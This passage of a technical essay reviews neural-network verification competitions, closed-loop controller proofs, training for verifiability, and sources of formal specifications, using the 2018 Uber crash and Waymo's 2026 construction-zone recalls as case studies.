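| PyRAT | 2,679 | 79% | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 78% | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 46% | 14 |
| Agate | 254 | 8% | 955 |

Agate's total mostly reflects a late software bug that made its counterexamples invalid. SuperSimple's results are more informative because the tool is deliberately basic. It searches for a violation, computes bounds once and never splits the problem into smaller ones. It found 85% as many violations as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs, so most of the extra techniques in the best tools help with proving properties.

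The 94% figure is not a reliable estimate of the chance of getting an answer for a new property. The participants vote on which benchmarks enter the regular track, and many tune their tools to those benchmarks, which could make the figure too high. It could also be too low, because the proposers of some image benchmarks removed the problems that a simple method could solve.

The year before, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) ranked seven tools on 16 regular benchmarks in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. α,β-CROWN came first that year too, solving 2,575 problems with no wrong answers. For other tools, the number of wrong answers depended heavily on the numerical tolerance for counterexamples. SobolBox had 55 when a counterexample had to violate the property exactly, and 437 when the organisers also accepted counterexamples that fell short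 of a violation by up to $10^{-6}$. With the same change, CORA went from 2 to 20 and NNV from 0 to 19.

These counts include only errors that somebody notices. If a tool wrongly reports a proof and no other tool finds the violation, the answer counts as correct. The SoundnessBench benchmark addresses this by hiding violations that ordinary searches tend to miss.

### Parameters and inputs

The largest network in either contest is VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs. Its 18 problems range from changing a single pixel to changing all of them, so the parameter count alone is a poor guide to what a proof would cover. At the other end, one benchmark uses vision transformers with at most 76,000 parameters, kept shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify.

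The number of inputs that vary often affects what can be proved more than the number of parameters does, since a tool can split five input ranges much more thoroughly than 150,000. One VNN-COMP benchmark reduces the number of inputs in a perception property by joining two networks, one that generates a camera image of a car at a given distance and one that estimates the distance from the image. The property is that the estimate is close to the given distance. The combined network has up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, which are the distance and four numbers that describe the surroundings.

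This is a practical version of the semantic robustness that Seshia and colleagues proposed, using a trained generator to model how scenes produce images. It lets an engineer write the property in metres instead of pixels. But the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, and nobody has proved that these include the images a real camera would capture.

Another way to make a property provable is to shrink the region it covers, but the region can become too small to include the disturbances that occur in practice. A benchmark for indoor robots includes the property that a classifier's answer stays the same when the camera moves slightly. One of the distances it uses is $10^{-5}$ m (0.01 mm), much less than a moving robot's camera would shake.

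### Closed loops

The networks in ARCH-COMP are far smaller. Sasaki and colleagues describe 12 problems in which no controller has more than about a thousand neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs. CORA was tested on 23 variants of these problems. It proved the property in 14 (one of them only for a smaller set of starting states), found a violation in seven and left two undecided.

In *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025) had applied five tools to the same 12 problems. Four of the tools were used again in 2026, with essentially the same verdicts. The main change was speed. After its developers rewrote some of its libraries, JuliaReach proved a property of a double pendulum in 14 minutes instead of 40, but it didn't settle any previously open problem. Here too, violations take much less time to establish. JuliaReach needed 0.4 s to show that another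 double-pendulum controller fails.

Tools can handle millions of parameters in one contest but struggle with a thousand neurons in the other, even though the same bounding methods apply in both. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains how to treat the controller and one step of the plant as a single calculation and bound the next state. The difficulty is that a closed-loop proof repeats this calculation, and each round starts from the previous round's over-estimate. Three of the problems show different ways in which this makes a proof computationally demanding.

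The docking spacecraft has only four state variables and a linear plant, yet no tool proved its speed limit for the full starting set. The limit is curved, and tools lose precision because they describe sets of states with simpler shapes. But JuliaReach proved the limit when the starting velocities were halved, so the curve can't be the only obstacle. The limit also leaves little margin. In the worst permitted start, overestimating each velocity component by about 5 mm/s is enough to make the result inconclusive.

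**Many control steps.** In CartPole, a cart has to balance a pole. From 8 to 10 s after the start, the cart's position, the pole's angle and its angular velocity must all be within 0.001 of zero. The controller acts every 0.02 s, so a tool has to analyze 500 control steps, compared with 50 for cruise control. If each step made the tool's estimate of the reachable states 1% wider than necessary, the estimate would be 1.6 times too wide after 50 steps and 145 times too wide after 500. Only CORA proved the property, in 227 s, and only with each of the four starting ranges cut to 40% of its width, which leaves less than 3% of the original starting set.

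**Many uncertain variables.** A quadrotor has 12 state variables, six of which can start anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4. The quadrotor must climb to an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 and stay there. CORA proved this in 33 s, while CROWN-Reach had to split the starting set and took 3,466 s. JuliaReach proved it only for a starting set with each of the six ranges a hundred times narrower, a trillionth of the original volume. Covering the rest with pieces of that size, at 10 s each, would take about 300,000 years on one machine.

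The quadrotor example also shows that how hard a property is to prove can depend on the tool. The three tools were applied to the same network, plant and requirement, and they differ mainly in how they represent sets of states.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

The navigation problem, in which a robot must avoid an obstacle and reach a goal, holds the property fixed and changes the training. Both controllers have two hidden layers of 64 neurons. For one of them, the developers represented the uncertainty about each state as a set and adjusted the weights using the whole set, not just single points. The proof times were:

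| Tool | Standard training | Training on sets |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 s | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 s | 22 s |
| JuliaReach | Not proved | 7.6 s |

For CORA, training made a roughly 180-fold difference without changing the size of the network. This is the most encouraging result in the competition for anyone who can still choose how to train a controller, but it comes from only one task and doesn't help with a network that a supplier has already delivered.

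Image classifiers show what such training can cost. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks trained to be provably robust, each with 10,000 test images of small photographs (CIFAR-10). The permitted change applies to every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Permitted change | Network | Correct | Correct and proved robust | Undecided after 1,000 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
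| 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 8/255 | Standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

The verifier leaves few cases undecided for networks trained for the larger change, but these networks misclassify more than 40% of ordinary images. In the first two rows, the wide network may be more robust than the narrower one, even though it looks less robust, because the verifier is too slow to decide every image. If all the undecided images turned out to be robust, the wide network would reach 74.6% and the narrower one 72.6%.

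### Changing what has to be proved

Control envelopes and certificates remove the need for the repeated rounds because they leave only a one-step property to check. A VNN-COMP benchmark called cersyve combines a controller, its plant and its certificate into one network, so that an ordinary network verifier can check the certificate's conditions over an entire bounded state space. The benchmark's systems have two to six state variables.

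However, someone has to find the envelope or certificate, and fitting the problem to the tools can change the problem. One related benchmark replaces a quadrotor's equations with a small network trained to imitate them, so that the model contains only ReLUs. A proof about this model applies to the original equations only if it also bounds the difference between the two.

Engineers can place bounds on just the values a perception network passes to the rest of the system, as perception contracts do. The computation needed for the proof about the rest of the system then doesn't depend on the number of pixels, but the evidence that the network satisfies the bounds still comes from samples.

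Statistical evidence can also replace the proof about the network itself. NNV has an optional method based on conformal prediction that handles large networks and many inputs better but gives only probabilistic guarantees. This trade is reasonable if everyone knows which kind of answer they are getting, but the contest's totals don't separate proofs from weaker evidence. SobolBox reports that a property holds when sampling and optimisation find no violation. Its developer acknowledges that this is unsound, yet 204 such answers counted as solved in 2026.

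For a small controller, I think it is fairly clearly best to train for verifiability if possible, and to look for a one-step property before attempting a proof over hundreds of rounds. Camera-based perception has no comparable route to a full proof, and a measured bound at the interface is usually the best available option.

### Foundation models

One reason foundation models cannot currently be verified is their size. They are mostly transformers, often with billions of parameters, whereas the contest's transformer classifiers had to be reduced to 76,000 parameters.

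The second reason would remain even with a much faster verifier. Zheng and colleagues point out that these models are stochastic and open-ended in meaning, and that the safety of a vehicle depends on how perception, reasoning, planning and control interact. There is no obvious formula for a "correct" answer to an arbitrary image and instruction, so there is nothing definite to give the verifier. They propose proving narrower things around the model:

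- **The description of the scene.** If the software keeps an explicit list of objects, positions and relations, a tool can check the reasoning that uses it.
- **Conversions between representations.** NeuroSymLand, a drone-landing system, turns perception outputs into probabilistic statements about the scene before it reasons about where to land. A proof could establish that the conversion preserves distances, relations and uncertainty.
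- **Interfaces and contracts.** These fix the units, coordinates and permitted values of what one component passes to the next, and the assumptions behind them.
- **Generated code and translations.** An independent checker can compare each output with its source, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it.
- **Monitors and safety constraints.** A tool can check these against the property they are meant to enforce.

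The proposal is plausible because most of these targets are conventional software with a definite right answer. It may also spare engineers from verifying the whole system again if an updated model still meets the same contracts and interface requirements. But none of the targets covers the step in which the model first describes the street, and the evidence for that step still comes from testing.

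### Results that would change this picture

A proof of the original docking or CartPole problem, confirmed by a second tool, would be the clearest sign of progress on closed loops. Finding out why these two problems are hard would be even more useful. The organisers could keep the docking limit curved but loosen it, or keep its margin and replace the curve with straight lines. For CartPole, they could train controllers for several control periods and see at which period the proofs start to fail.

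Tests on larger networks would help too, and Sasaki and colleagues call for them. If the tools could handle a 100,000-neuron controller on the navigation task, size would look much less important than the property and the training. If they could handle only a set-trained version, that would be a strong argument for making such training standard, provided the controller still performed well.

For networks in isolation, an important future result would be proofs that an independent program can check, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal for the contest. Such proofs would matter more than raising 94% to 97%, because a safety case depends on the answer being correct.

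Programming effort is becoming less of a constraint. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe used the coding assistant Claude Code to build Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, in two months. If someone builds closed-loop tools as quickly and the same problems stay open, the obstacle is more likely to be the methods or the properties than a shortage of programmers.

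## Finding a suitable specification

A faster verifier doesn't help if the property it checks is wrong or has not been written. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang et al., 2024) calls this a chicken-and-egg problem, because engineers train a network when they can't write an exact rule for the task, but they need such a rule to verify the network.

Specifying the whole system avoids having to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, but system requirements are rarely complete either. Zheng and colleagues find that these requirements are scattered across regulations, engineering documents, operating procedures, incident reports and people's unstated expectations. "Maintain a safe distance" is not yet a precise property because it gives no number, and the right number depends on the speed, the road surface and what the car in front might do.

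A proof doesn't reveal such gaps. Katz and colleagues discovered the error in Property 2 of ACAS Xu only because nearly every network violated it. When a network satisfies a wrong property, the tool reports success and nobody has a reason to recheck the property.

### Requirements from engineers

The obvious source of a specification is the people who know the machine. *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* (Fink, Adiego et al.) describes how a requirement reaches a verifier. A safety engineer states it in general terms after a risk analysis, a control engineer turns it into concrete limits, and an expert in formal methods writes the formula. They often have to repeat this several times.

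In their example, a temperature should stabilise around 30 °C and must never exceed 60 °C. In signal temporal logic, this becomes

$$
\begin{aligned}
&G_{[0,\infty)}\,(T \le 60)\\
&F_{[0,a]}\;G_{[0,\infty)}\,(|T - 30| \le b)
\end{aligned}
$$

The 60 °C limit translates directly into a formula. The 30 °C target needs a deadline $a$ and a tolerance $b$, which the engineers didn't mention, so the person writing the formula has to ask them for both.

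CERN researchers have checked properties of this kind on a network that controls a cooling tower. One question was whether the fans can run in a certain speed range. Verifiers prove statements about all inputs, so the researchers specified the opposite, that the fan speed never falls in that range. Unlike with Property 3 of ACAS Xu, a counterexample is then the hoped-for result, because it is an input that puts the fan speed in the range. However, the search covers every input the network accepts, so the counterexample may be a combination of temperatures that never occurs at the plant.

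There is also evidence that writing requirements formally is useful in itself. *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (2025) describes a project without a neural network, on software that keeps people out of areas exposed to particle beams at the German laboratory GSI. It reports that formalising the requirements reduced ambiguity, and that the developers then corrected the program where it departed from the requirements.

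Simulation can overstate how well a system meets its requirements. Farrell and colleagues describe a robot arm for grasping space debris. Engineers formalised 20 requirements for the arm in FRET, a NASA tool that accepts restricted English with a fixed meaning. Some requirements that seemed satisfied in simulation were not fully met on the physical hardware because of its limits.

This source's main weakness is that it covers only what the people involved think of. They also have to understand one another. Control engineers talk about convergence and stability, while formal-methods experts talk about temporal logic, and Fink and colleagues report that this commonly leads to misunderstandings.

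### Traffic and aviation law

The law is an attractive source of specifications because it already contains written rules for human drivers and pilots. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) warns that replacing "driver" with "autonomous system" in the Highway Code would still leave the document ambiguous; when a person takes a driving test, the examiner interprets the rules.

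Some rules translate easily. Under the British Rules of the Air, two aircraft that approach each other head-on, with a danger of collision, must both turn right:

$$G\,(\mathit{headOn} \wedge \mathit{danger} \Rightarrow \mathit{turnRight})$$

Sogokon and colleagues describe a study that wrote this rule and two others in temporal logic and checked them against a model of an unmanned aircraft. They consider it impractical to formalise the complete document, which has about 15,000 words. Other rules depend on a word that has no measurable meaning. German law forbids drivers from endangering anyone behind them when they pull out to overtake, and the researchers who formalised that rule had to define "endangering" themselves.

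Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, tried to do this for the whole idea of driving with reasonable care. Its proposal, responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), starts from five common-sense rules, one of which is not to hit anyone from behind. RSS turns that rule into a minimum gap. Let $v_r$ and $v_f$ be the speeds of the rear and front cars. The rear car may accelerate at up to $a$ during its response time $\rho$ and then brakes at $b$ or more, while the front car brakes at no more than $B$. The gap must be at least

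$$d_{min} = v_r\rho + \frac{a\rho^2}{2} + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2B}$$

or zero if this is negative. With no response time, it is the same calculation as the highway envelope of Prebet and colleagues. For two cars at 30 m/s, with $a = 2$ and $B = 8$ m/s², it gives:

| Response time | Rear car's guaranteed braking | Minimum gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 5 m/s² | 55 m |
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 79 m |
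| 1 s | 5 m/s² | 77 m |
| 1 s | 4 m/s² | 103 m |

All four rows are correct applications of the same rule, and all four give a gap larger than the 52 m in the competition's cruise-control problem. A duty of reasonable care doesn't determine which row is right. A larger gap is safer when the car ahead brakes, but it takes up more road and makes other drivers more likely to cut in. Sogokon and colleagues add that any interpretation has to follow social norms, which may change.

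Critics object that RSS aims to keep the car from causing accidents rather than to avoid accidents altogether. One of its five rules partly addresses this objection by requiring the car to avoid any accident it can avoid without causing another. However, a car that obeys RSS can still be in a crash that somebody else caused.

### Patterns inside the network

Engineers can also look for a specification inside the trained network. A neural activation pattern records whether each ReLU is active or outputs zero, with 1 for active, 0 for inactive and * for "either". In a network with four neurons, the pattern (1, 0, *, *) fixes two of them and leaves the others free. For a pattern $A$ and a label $c$, the property is

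$$\forall x : \; x \text{ shows the pattern } A \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{class}(f(x)) = c$$

The precondition no longer describes a box around an example. It covers whatever inputs produce the pattern, however oddly shaped that region is.

Patterns with fewer fixed neurons cover more inputs but make the property harder to prove. Geng and colleagues therefore start from a detailed pattern, change one neuron's entry to *, and use the verifier Marabou to check whether the property still holds. They keep the change if it does and restore the entry if it doesn't, then move on to the next neuron.

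They illustrate the idea on ACAS Xu, for a head-on encounter in which the previous advisory was "clear of conflict". The table gives the share of the "weak left" region that each kind of specification covers:

| Specification | Share covered |
|---|---|
| Boxes around three example inputs | 4.2% |
| Patterns learned from each example separately | 7.6% |
| One pattern learned from the three examples together | 10.6% |
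| One pattern learned from the whole region | 26.4% |
| The same kind of pattern with unneeded neurons freed | 32.4% |

This is a large improvement on boxes, but it still leaves two thirds of the region uncovered. The method also needs many calls to a verifier. For VGG-19, a large image classifier, Geng and colleagues could only estimate which neurons matter, because verifying the resulting patterns was impractical.

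A more basic objection is that the pattern comes from the same network it is used to check. If the network advises "weak left" in a situation where turning left leads to a near collision, that input may well show the "weak left" pattern, and the proof will still succeed. No aviation expert could spot the mistake by reading 300 neuron states. A verified pattern may be more useful at run time, since software can check with little computation whether the current input shows it and be more cautious when it doesn't.

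### Mining recorded runs

Specification mining infers properties from a system's observed behavior. In *Mining Requirements from Closed-Loop Control Models* (2013), Jin, Donzé, Deshmukh and Seshia start from a temporal-logic formula with a number missing. Their method finds the number that makes the formula as strict as possible while every recorded run still satisfies it, then uses falsification to look for a run that violates the formula. If it finds one, it adds that run to the data and fits the number again.

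The template $G_{[0,5]}(D \ge c)$ for cruise control has an unknown constant $c$, and $D$ is the gap. In the run tabulated near the beginning, the ego car held 30 m/s and the gap shrank to 68 m, so the first candidate is $c = 68$. A falsifier that is allowed to vary the starting speeds soon finds a run where the ego car drives at 30.2 m/s and the gap shrinks to 67 m, so the candidate drops to $c = 67$.

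The mined property is true of this car but nearly worthless as a safety requirement, because the car later hits the lead car. Mining describes what a system does, including its faults, so somebody has to decide whether that behaviour is acceptable. Mining can still be useful. Jin and colleagues found a bug in a prototype diesel-engine controller this way, and engineers can also use a mined property to check whether a later version of the software behaves differently.

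### Drafts by language models

Language models can read regulations and accident reports, which earlier mining tools could not do well. Zheng and colleagues describe two systems that use language models to produce tests for self-driving software. TARGET works from traffic law, and SAFE works from reports of real crashes, including the road sketches in them.

TARGET and SAFE do not use the language model to write the simulator program directly. In TARGET, the model translates a traffic rule into a small, purpose-built formal language. Conventional software checks the result against that language, then searches for a suitable route and fills in the details of the scene. According to Zheng and colleagues, this separation makes the generated tests more accurate, and an engineer can trace each test back to the rule it came from. SAFE uses the model to extract who was involved in a crash, how they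 moved and what the conditions were, then builds scenarios that repeat or vary the crash.

A traffic code covers situations that may never have caused an accident, but it omits those its drafters didn't foresee. Accident reports contain such unforeseen situations, but only after they have led to a crash.

The main danger is a formula that is well formed and means something else. Sogokon and colleagues quote a rule for European trains: after an automatic emergency stop, the brakes must stay on until the train is standing still and the driver has acknowledged the stop. A natural translation is

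$$G\,\big(\mathit{trip} \Rightarrow \mathit{brake}\;U\;(\mathit{standstill} \wedge \mathit{acknowledged})\big)$$

But $U$ also requires the awaited event to happen eventually. If the driver has fainted, a train that stands safely forever with its brakes on violates the formula. The rule needs a weaker "until" that allows the wait to go on indefinitely. A syntax checker can't detect this mistake because both versions are syntactically valid.

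Req2LTL, a translation tool that combines a language model with fixed rules, was tested by its developers in 2025 on a set of aerospace requirements. All its formulas were well formed, and 88.4% had the right meaning. For a system with 20 requirements, like the debris-grasping arm, that rate would produce two or three wrong formulas on average. If the errors were independent, all 20 would be right only about 8% of the time, compared with 82% if the accuracy were 99%. Language models have improved a great deal since then, so the 2025 figure is a poor guide to what the best ones can do now, but accuracy has to be very high before people can stop checking the formulas.

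Zheng and colleagues treat every generated specification as a candidate and want it to include a record of its origin, its assumptions and the checks it has passed.

### Checking a specification

Some mistakes in a specification can be found without knowing what its author meant. A solver can check satisfiability, that is, whether any run could meet all the requirements. If none can, the requirements contradict each other.

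A satisfiability check misses a common kind of conflict. Suppose a car must brake for an obstacle and must not brake when a lorry is close behind. The two rules are satisfiable, because any run on an empty road meets both. It is better to check realisability, which means that some controller can meet the rules whatever the traffic does. These rules are not realisable, because an obstacle may appear while a lorry is close behind.

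Vacuity is the opposite problem, a property that holds because its condition never occurs. Seshia and colleagues specify an emergency braking system as follows:

$$G\,(\mathit{moving} \Rightarrow \mathit{distance} > \Delta)$$

A car that never moves satisfies the requirement to keep a safe distance whenever it is moving. A tool can detect such cases by replacing the conclusion with "false" and trying the proof again. If it can still prove $G(\mathit{moving} \Rightarrow \mathit{false})$, the car never moves, and the original proof does not show that it would keep a safe distance if it did. The engineer can then fix the car or the model, and add a requirement that the car reaches its destination.

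Neither check can establish that a sensible-looking formula is the one people wanted. Showing engineers runs of the system instead of formulas helps with this. A tool can generate one run that barely satisfies the property and another that barely violates it, then ask whether the engineer would put the boundary between them. Someone who has never seen temporal logic can judge whether 51 m of clear road in front of a car is too little. However, the method depends on which runs the tool selects, and an engineer may approve ten of them without seeing one that would reveal a mistake in the formula.

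Recorded accidents are a harder test of a specification. If a formula holds throughout the record of a crash, satisfying it is not enough to prevent crashes of that type.

### The Uber crash of 2018

In March 2018, a test car with Uber's self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its report in 2019, with a reconstruction of what the software did:

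| Seconds before impact | Software's response |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects her by radar and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "other" and "vehicle" |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | Changes to "other" and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Changes back to "bicycle", recognises that a collision is imminent and starts a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and begins to slow the car |

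The sensors worked, first detecting her when the car was about 110 m away and travelling at 44 mph (20 m/s). Braking at 7 m/s² would have stopped it within 28 m. But the design did not account for pedestrians crossing the road away from a crossing, and the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it ignored her previous positions when predicting her path, so it had trouble determining that she was crossing the road.

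Uber had added the delay because the software often raised false alarms, and braking suddenly without cause is also dangerous. The human operator was supposed to take over during that second, but she was looking at her phone. The Board named this as the probable cause of the crash and also criticised Uber's risk assessment and its supervision of operators. If the car had braked at 7 m/s² from 1.2 s before impact, it would have reached the same point at roughly 8 m/s instead of 17 m/s.

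Applying three plausible properties to this record gives the following results:

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| The car gives way to every pedestrian on a crossing | Satisfied, because she was not on a crossing |
| The car starts to slow within one second of recognising a hazard | Satisfied |
| While moving, the car stays more than 2 m from everything | Violated |

The rule about crossings is vacuous here. The one-second rule is worse, because the delay that helped make the crash so severe would have satisfied it. The distance rule detects the failure because it doesn't depend on how the software classified her. It is violated only a tenth of a second before impact, too late to serve as a warning, but a verifier or falsifier searching for violations in advance could have found runs like this one if its model of the environment let people cross anywhere.

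### Waymo and construction zones in 2026

Waymo's driverless taxis have far better software than Uber's test car had, but unforeseen conditions still cause them to make mistakes. Waymo's recall filing with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, describes 13 times its cars entered freeway construction zones (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane.

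Waymo said its software had failed to recognise the construction zones, had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Wrong priorities are a specification problem even when perception works. Avoiding hazards and staying out of closed lanes are both sensible requirements, but the specification also has to rank them for situations where the car can't easily do both. Waymo changed the recognition and the priorities, made the cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone, and had updated the whole fleet by 29 June.

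In November, three Waymo cars again entered an active closure, on Highway 101 near Burlingame. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that California barred the company from the state's freeways starting 11 November, citing recurring entries into construction zones and a car that tried to pass highway patrol vehicles while they were holding back traffic. Waymo said that the incidents near the Highway 101 site caused no collisions or injuries. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company then recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, both for entering closed freeway lanes and for failing to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand.

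By then, construction zones were an expected hazard. The difficulty was describing all the forms they take, with cones, signs, police cars and people waving, and getting the car to respond correctly to each. Even the right kind of response can be inadequate. In May, for an earlier recall, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) recorded that on faster roads a Waymo car might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. That behavior would have satisfied a property that required the car only to slow down.

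### What the standards ask for

Road-safety standards used to concentrate on faults. ISO 26262 deals with hardware and software failures, but the Uber crash did not depend on any such failure. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design or its specification is inadequate. It classifies situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the manufacturer knows about them, and the manufacturer should reduce both the known and the unknown hazardous situations. Testing and field experience can reveal unknown hazards, as happened with Waymo's construction zones, which the manufacturer must then address.

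ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance for AI in road vehicles. It is a "publicly available specification", a provisional document that ISO may later turn into a full standard. Fink and colleagues report that ISO/PAS 8800 and two related ISO/IEC documents recommend formal methods for high-risk systems. They base CERN's process for turning a risk analysis into a formula on the same documents. The process industry's standard, IEC 61511, doesn't yet cover neural networks in safety functions.

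In aviation, the European regulator EASA published a second concept paper on machine learning in 2024. It covers systems that assist people or share tasks with them. EASA asks applicants to define the operating conditions and derive their data requirements from those conditions. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on more detailed specifications. The SAE, an engineering standards body, has been developing ARP6983 (ED-324 in Europe) jointly with its European counterpart. The document was still a draft when Valot and colleagues used it in 2025.

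None of these documents states the property to prove. The manufacturer is expected to identify hazards, describe the operating conditions and justify the evidence. This is reasonable for documents that must cover many kinds of machine, but a manufacturer can follow the process carefully and still choose a one-second delay.

### Who can say what is wanted

Zheng and colleagues are optimistic that language models can relieve the specification bottleneck. They imagine a "living" specification that links each regulation to the formulas, tests and run-time monitors derived from it, and that changes when the system encounters something new. A language model can read every crash report and every state's traffic code, and it can redraft a formula each time a solver finds a contradiction, which no team of engineers has time to do.

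The opposing view is that only people can say what they want. A checker can confirm that a proof is correct, but not that the theorem is about the right thing. Murray, too, audited the definitions behind the AI-assisted proofs about rounding. The table of following distances also supports this view. The law contains neither 55 m nor 103 m, so a better translation of it can't determine which distance to use.

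Both sides have a good case, because they are mostly talking about different parts of the work. Machines can probably take over finding forgotten situations and writing correct formulas, which people have not done especially well. Deciding how much delay or risk to accept in exchange for safety is a choice, and the people who bear the consequences have a claim to make it. Zheng and colleagues themselves keep human review in the process, but the two sides still disagree about how much that review can achieve when a person has to approve hundreds of plausible machine-written formulas.

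To measure this, researchers could ask a language model and a team of engineers to each write a specification from the same regulations and accident records up to some date. They would then apply both specifications to later incidents, such as the flooded lanes and construction closures of 2026, after checking that the model had not seen them in training. They would compare how many incidents each specification flags, how often it flags ordinary good driving, and how many hours of expert work it required.

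The researchers should also plant known errors in some drafts, such as the wrong kind of "until", and count how many the reviewers catch. If reviewers catch nearly all of them, machine drafting with human approval looks sound. If they miss most of them, human review adds little protection. Finally, several groups, including engineers, cyclists and pedestrians, could independently choose the numbers in the same draft. Close agreement would suggest that a machine could learn the choice from examples. If the groups disagree about the following distance or the acceptable delay, more accurate drafting won't resolve the disagreement.
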